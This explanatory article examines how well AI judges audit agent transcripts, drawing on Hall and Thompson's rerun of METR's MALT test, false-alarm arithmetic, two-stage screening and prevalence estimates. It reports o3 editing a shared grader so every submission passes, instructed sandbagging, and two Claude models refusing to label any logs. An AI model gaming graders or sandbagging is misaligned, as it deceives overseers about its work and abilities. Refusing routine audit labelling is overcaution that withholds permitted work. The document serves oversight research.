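Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran that test with two of METR's original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models, which they call auditors, seem to have been single judges, each given a log and a prompt close to METR's original. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that can open files or run code.

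At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately underperforming to hide an ability). In one clear case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Its reasoning described the trick, and the label from every model that reviewed the log matched the human label.

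The sandbagging result may not carry over to real cases. In most of MALT's examples, researchers told the model to sabotage a task, then edited the instruction out of the recorded reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave fewer or different traces.

Two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the wording close to METR's to keep the results comparable. A company that screens transcripts automatically would need a plan for refusals, because an unjudged case can look like a pass in the totals.

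### Why most flags can be false

When misbehaviour is rare, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms even if it catches nearly every case and has a false-positive rate of only 5%. Suppose a company screens 100,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain misbehaviour, using a judge with 98% recall and that false-positive rate. The judge flags 980 of the 1,000 bad transcripts and 4,950 of the 99,000 others, so only about 17% of its 5,930 flags are correct.

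The table shows the same judge on 100,000 transcripts with different amounts of misbehaviour.

| Transcripts with misbehaviour | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 49,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but as misbehaviour becomes rarer, there are more innocent transcripts for it to flag by mistake. A test set in which half the transcripts are bad would therefore give a very misleading idea of how many false alarms reviewers will face.

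For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of misbehaviour. That means about 1% in the example, and about 0.1% if only one transcript in 1,000 is bad. To be 95% confident that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a team would need to run it on about 3,000 transcripts known to contain no misbehaviour and get no false alarms.

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Hall and Thompson also found this trade-off and concluded that the models they could test are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour.

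People have to review whatever the judge flags. At ten minutes each, 5,930 flags would take nearly 1,000 hours, five-sixths of it spent on false alarms, and nobody could review one of the Hugging Face transcripts in ten minutes. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, according to Krywko's September 2026 article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Chiodo also thinks that having a million documents helps an auditor no more than having none, and that auditors mainly need access to the staff. Demand for qualified reviewers may grow, as METR has already piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

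### Sending flagged cases to an agent

A company could use a single judge to screen every transcript and an agent judge to check only the ones the single judge flags. If the single judge flagged o3's transcript, the agent could compare the scoring function with the original and run o3's program through a clean copy of the grader. If the single judge flagged another transcript only because the model mentioned the grader, the same check would show that the grader was unchanged, and the agent could clear the transcript.

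Suppose the agent confirms 95% of the real cases it receives and 10% of the false alarms. These rates are assumptions, since there is little direct evidence on how well such a second check works. The table uses the earlier prices of $0.28 for a single judge's verdict and $5.60 for an agent's.

| | Single judge only | Single judge, then agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model cost | $28,000 | $61,200 |
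| Flags left for people | 5,930 | 1,426 |
| Share of those that are real | 17% | 65% |
| Real cases missed | 20 | 69 |

The second check costs about $33,200 and avoids 4,504 human reviews, which is about $7.40 per review avoided. If a review takes an expert ten minutes, the check saves money when the expert's time costs more than about $44 an hour. Sending all 100,000 transcripts to the agent would cost $560,000, about nine times as much as the two stages together.

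A smaller model could make the first stage cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol, which would bring the two-stage total down to about $38,800. This works only if Luna screens as well as Sol, which the team would have to test on its own transcripts.

The agent shortened the list, but it also dismissed 49 real cases that the first judge had caught. People could check a sample of the dismissed cases to estimate how often this happens.

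The agent's 10% error rate may also be too low, because it applies to transcripts that the first judge has already wrongly flagged, which are harder than ordinary innocent ones. If the agent runs on the same model and reads the same text, it may make the same mistake, as METR's second analysis agent did. If it wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, people would have 3,406 flags to review and only 27% would be real. The agent therefore needs evidence that the first judge didn't have, such as the files themselves. It also shouldn't see the first judge's verdict, because Brown and colleagues found that a note from an earlier reviewer can override what a judge has just checked for itself.

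An agent probably helps less with sandbagging than with reward hacking. It can find an altered scoring function in the files, but a poor answer looks the same whether the model failed on purpose or did its best. The agent could run the task again under different instructions to see whether the model does better, but this costs more and may not show whether the first failure was deliberate.

A second check cannot recover a case that the first judge never flagged. A company could reduce those 20 misses by lowering the threshold for a flag. Suppose this raises the first judge's recall to 99.5% but its false-positive rate to 15%. The agent would then have to check 15,845 transcripts instead of 5,930, which would cost another $55,500, and it would send people about 1,000 more flags. The company would catch about 14 more real cases, at nearly $4,000 each in model use alone, compared with an average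 of $66 under the original, stricter threshold.

### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Hall and Thompson are much more positive about using AI auditors to measure how common bad behaviour is. Someone who only wants the rate doesn't need to know which flags are false, only roughly how many, and can subtract them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

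In the example, the judge flags 5.93% of transcripts, and five in six of those flags are wrong. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 0.93%, and dividing that by 0.93 still gives the true rate of 1%.

This correction requires an accurate false-positive rate, especially when the behaviour is rare. If the judge's real false-positive rate on these transcripts were 4.5% and the company still subtracted 5%, its estimate would be 0.47%, less than half the true rate. The same mistake hardly matters for a common behaviour. If 20% of transcripts showed the behaviour, the estimate would be 19.6%.

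Having people check a random sample of the flags is safer. If they review 300 of the 5,930 and find that about 50 are real, they can estimate with 95% confidence that between 0.7% and 1.3% of all transcripts are bad. Without the judge, they would have to read about 6,000 random transcripts to get an equally narrow range. The judge can therefore save about 95% of the reading, even though most of its flags are false.

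The sample of flags can't show what the judge missed, so this estimate still relies on the 98% recall. Checking 300 unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much. Probably none would contain misbehaviour, but that result would still be compatible with misbehaviour in up to 1% of the 94,070 transcripts the judge passed, or more than 900. Labelled collections such as MALT are useful partly for this reason, provided their misbehaviour resembles what the company is looking for.

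METR also got more dependable answers when it asked about totals. Its AI classifier was bad at distinguishing agents' attempts to trick the scorer from their attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories and could still show how the agents' activity shifted over several days. To check how complete its transcripts were, METR tried to trace 100 random messages from the agents' message board to the agents that wrote them. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

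A security team that has to find every leaked password can't rely on a judge's average performance. If there are 1,000 bad transcripts and the judge's misses are independent, the judge needs a recall of about 99.995% to have a 95% chance of catching them all. With only ten bad transcripts, it needs about 99.5%, which is still far above the best results on MALT's sandbagging cases.
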